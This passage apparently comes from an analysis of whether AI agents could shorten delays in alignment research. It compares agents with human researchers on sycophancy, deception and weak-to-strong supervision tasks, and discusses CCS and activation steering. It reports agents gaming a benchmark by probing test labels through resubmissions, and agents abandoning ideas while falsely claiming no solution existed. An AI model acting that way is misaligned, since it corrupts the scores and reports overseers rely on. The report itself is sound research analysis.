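### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 in total. They could use AI assistants to find papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. The team then implemented each proposal and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

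The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. That average includes three behaviours where there was little to beat, because no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could test a method and revise it if it failed. The agents' score is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If, hypothetically, 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. The team adds that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

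The comparison is more informative about the cost of trying methods. At $150 an hour, a researcher spending one hour on each of 150 methods would cost $22,500. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processor, so five of them cost at most $960 for 48 hours. Agents therefore make trials much cheaper for problems that have a reliable score.

### New methods or old ones recombined

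Most of the agents' methods recombined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model to favour one answer over another.

Activation steering was one of the common components, appearing in 24% of methods overall and 74% of those in the main sycophancy run, including the winner. That method steered the model away from sycophancy, then trained the unsteered model to match the steered model's next-word probabilities. The agents didn't have to discover steering, because by 2026 any survey of safety methods would include it.

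Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with some ingredients forbidden to test which ones mattered. When the agents could only train the model on example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap, or 6.0% if the answers had to come from public datasets. Also allowing one known technique, matching next-word probabilities, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions the figure was 26.4%, so that technique accounted for most of the gain.

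On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were both to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model could not succeed by contradicting everything. This is a sensible use of contrast pairs, but it refines an existing approach.

The team also had language models rate the novelty of each idea from 1 to 100. The winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, slightly above the human ideas at 36 and 41. When the agents could test only ideas that a language model rated as surprising, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. In the audits, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Language models may be poor judges of originality, but the result suggests that agents can produce less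 obvious ideas when required to.

The methods grew more complex during every run of the search, although complexity was only weakly related to score among methods from the same stage. The winners that Chen and colleagues describe in detail are elaborate combinations, unlike the simple techniques that people overlooked before 2022.

### Weak supervision and the return of CCS

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem closer to the one behind CCS (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. This imitates people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a strong model that reaches 75% with the weak labels scores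 0.75.

Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents were free to invent their own methods, while the two people tuned existing ones.

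One of the agents' best methods, which scored 0.93, built on CCS. It fits a CCS probe to the strong model and gives more weight to training examples where the probe and the weak model agree. The probe sorts answers into two groups without identifying which is true, so the method chooses the labeling that agrees more often with the weak model. The agents found a good use for a neglected technique, but the technique was already in the literature when they started.

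Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many research directions that the team had expected to fail. This is probably the best evidence here that agents could shorten some discovery lags. People had doubted steering and CCS before they worked, and an agent that costs $22 an hour can test an idea that a person would not spend a week on.

The methods transferred only partly to other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects that it had not found a good way to elicit the model's own judgements.

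The agents also found ways to cheat that the team had not predicted. One was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit, and see whether the score went up, which reveals the correct label. In the August experiment, monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. No winning method came from those 39 attempts.

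Agents also tend to have the same ideas. In the April experiment, agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few, such as training the model on its own predictions. Giving each agent a different starting direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. In August, however, starting from a researcher's idea made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. On jailbreaks, teams of five agents that each started from a different human idea had more variety at first, but lost that extra variety within about 20 methods. A thousand copies of one model may therefore add far fewer independent attempts than a thousand people would under the waiting-time model.

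### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no automatic score. They gave an agent a central question from each of two conference papers, which were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers from the original projects to review what it wrote. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables is receiving data unlike what it was set up for.

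The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as in the August experiment, and had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. They completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers liked the literature searches and found the first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

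The agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. On the other question, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist, although it had more than 100 hours left. No draft from either agent passed its separate review step, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

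An agent that abandons ideas quickly could still have found steering, which gave striking results in the first hour. The same agent would probably have dropped CCS, which showed nothing at first, and might have written a paper claiming that no truth direction existed.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find real data, but it used up its budget in just over two days.

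The same model did well in August and badly on the open questions, so the task probably explains most of the difference, though the software around the model also differed. In August, an agent received a clear score after each half-hour of training, whereas on the open questions it had to judge for itself whether a poor result came from a bad idea or a bad test. AI reviewers might eventually provide a substitute score, since they raised many of the same objections as human reviewers. But the experiment cannot show whether they can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

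### Where a ready score would have helped

The historical cases only partly resemble the scored tasks. Once someone has a list of true and false statements and asks for the most accurate classifier, an agent would very likely try a linear probe within an hour.

Steering looks like a good candidate for the same approach. Researchers were already measuring how well they could control the sentiment of GPT-2's text in 2019, and an agent trying to raise scores on that measure might well have added a difference vector. But it might also have moved on without recognizing what it had found. A leaderboard would probably have ranked the method below others, as AxBench did, even though much of the method's value is as a research tool.

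CCS fits least well. Its accuracy is easy to score on questions that people can check, but someone first had to ask whether a truth direction could be found without labels, which by Burns's account had seemed impossible. With labels available, a search for the highest accuracy would have led to the supervised probe. Forbidding labels makes sense only if the goal is a method that works on questions nobody can label.

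People supplied the questions in all of these 2026 experiments. Chen and colleagues chose the ten behaviours and their benchmarks, Wen and colleagues chose the problem of weak supervision, and the reviewers for Kirgis and colleagues formulated the agents' questions. The experiments therefore show how quickly agents can work on a known problem, but provide little evidence about whether agents would notice a problem that people had not already identified.

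### Would more machine labour speed up alignment?

Wen and colleagues write that alignment has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They hope that agents will take over the well-specified problems so that people can spend more time on vague and risky ones. They expect designing good measures to become the main difficulty, which implies that the field will be short of good questions rather than researchers' time.

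Extra labour might help safety research more than capabilities research if safety experiments need less computing power. The August experiment fits this, since each method needed only half an hour on one graphics processor. But Chen and colleagues worry that the advantage will not last, because serious failures in future models may appear only during tasks that take days. Each safety trial would then be slow, while capabilities researchers would still get quick feedback.

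Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research separates empirical work, where experiments provide feedback, from conceptual work, where people must rely more on judging arguments. He expects empirical work to be easier to automate safely, and hopes it will help with conceptual work. The three techniques needed both kinds of work. Testing them was empirical, but deciding that a model's knowledge might differ from its answers, and that this mattered, was conceptual. If he is right, agents like those of 2026 could have shortened the delay in testing much more than the delay in the conceptual work.

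Bowkis and colleagues place the invention of new research paradigms and measures at a later stage of automation, when people mainly evaluate results and allocate resources. They worry more that agents will produce convincing research with undetected errors than that agents will find nothing. One reason is that studies by copies of the same model can share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten studies rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. More machine hours would then increase people's confidence by more than the results justify.

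*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, which treats institutional capacity as the main limit, also disputes the forecast that most alignment research will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Some forecasters infer this from the assumption that such research will speed up in step with AI capabilities.

The experiments offer some evidence that institutions matter. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Chen and colleagues worked with the company and could let Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 raised that version's audit score to 65% in about 60 hours, while the released model scored 72%. Outside researchers could not have run that experiment, even with more agents. Lack of access does not explain the rejected papers, though, because those agents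 had money and computing time left when they stopped.

### A knowledge-cutoff test

A fairer test of whether agents would have shortened the lags would run them on a capable model trained only on text from before December 2021, so that they had not seen the answers. That text would cover word-vector arithmetic, linear probes and early work on controlling GPT-2, but not CCS, activation addition or the report that described the vault problem. The agents would have the language models of the time, such as GPT-2-XL, T5 and GPT-J, and enough computing power to run them.

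The instructions should not give away the question. Different groups of agents could receive different amounts of help:

| Instruction | What the agents must supply |
|---|---|
| Make it safer to rely on a language model when people cannot check its answers | The question and the method |
| Find out whether a model's activations contain correct answers that its output does not | A method, including the idea of doing without labels |
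| Find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels | The method only |

If agents usually succeeded with the last instruction and rarely with the first, the hard part was thinking to ask the question. If they did about equally well with all three, the limit was probably research time. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as success, run each version many times, and record the failures. They could also use the number of agent hours before the first success to estimate how often a worker finds such an idea, which is an input to the waiting-time model.

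None of the 2026 experiments with automated researchers described above was a test of this kind. *IdeaScientist* (2026) is loosely related. Its agents generate research proposals by searching only papers from before a cutoff date, and one of them looks for a limitation that existing solutions share. But restricting the search does not remove what the underlying model learned in training, so a model trained on text about CCS could still propose it.

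Training a suitable model would be the main obstacle. Existing models trained on text from before 2022 were too weak to run a research project. A new one would need a large collection of reliably dated text, but web pages change after publication. Developers also train today's agents partly on material that other models wrote, which could introduce knowledge from after the cutoff. Asking the finished model about events and papers from 2022 would catch some of these leaks.

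A forward-looking version of the experiment needs no special model. Researchers could give current agents a broad alignment problem, store their proposals with a date, and test a random sample along with the ones experts prefer. If some of the proposals that experts passed over were simple methods that worked, that would be evidence that people are still leaving easy experiments untried.
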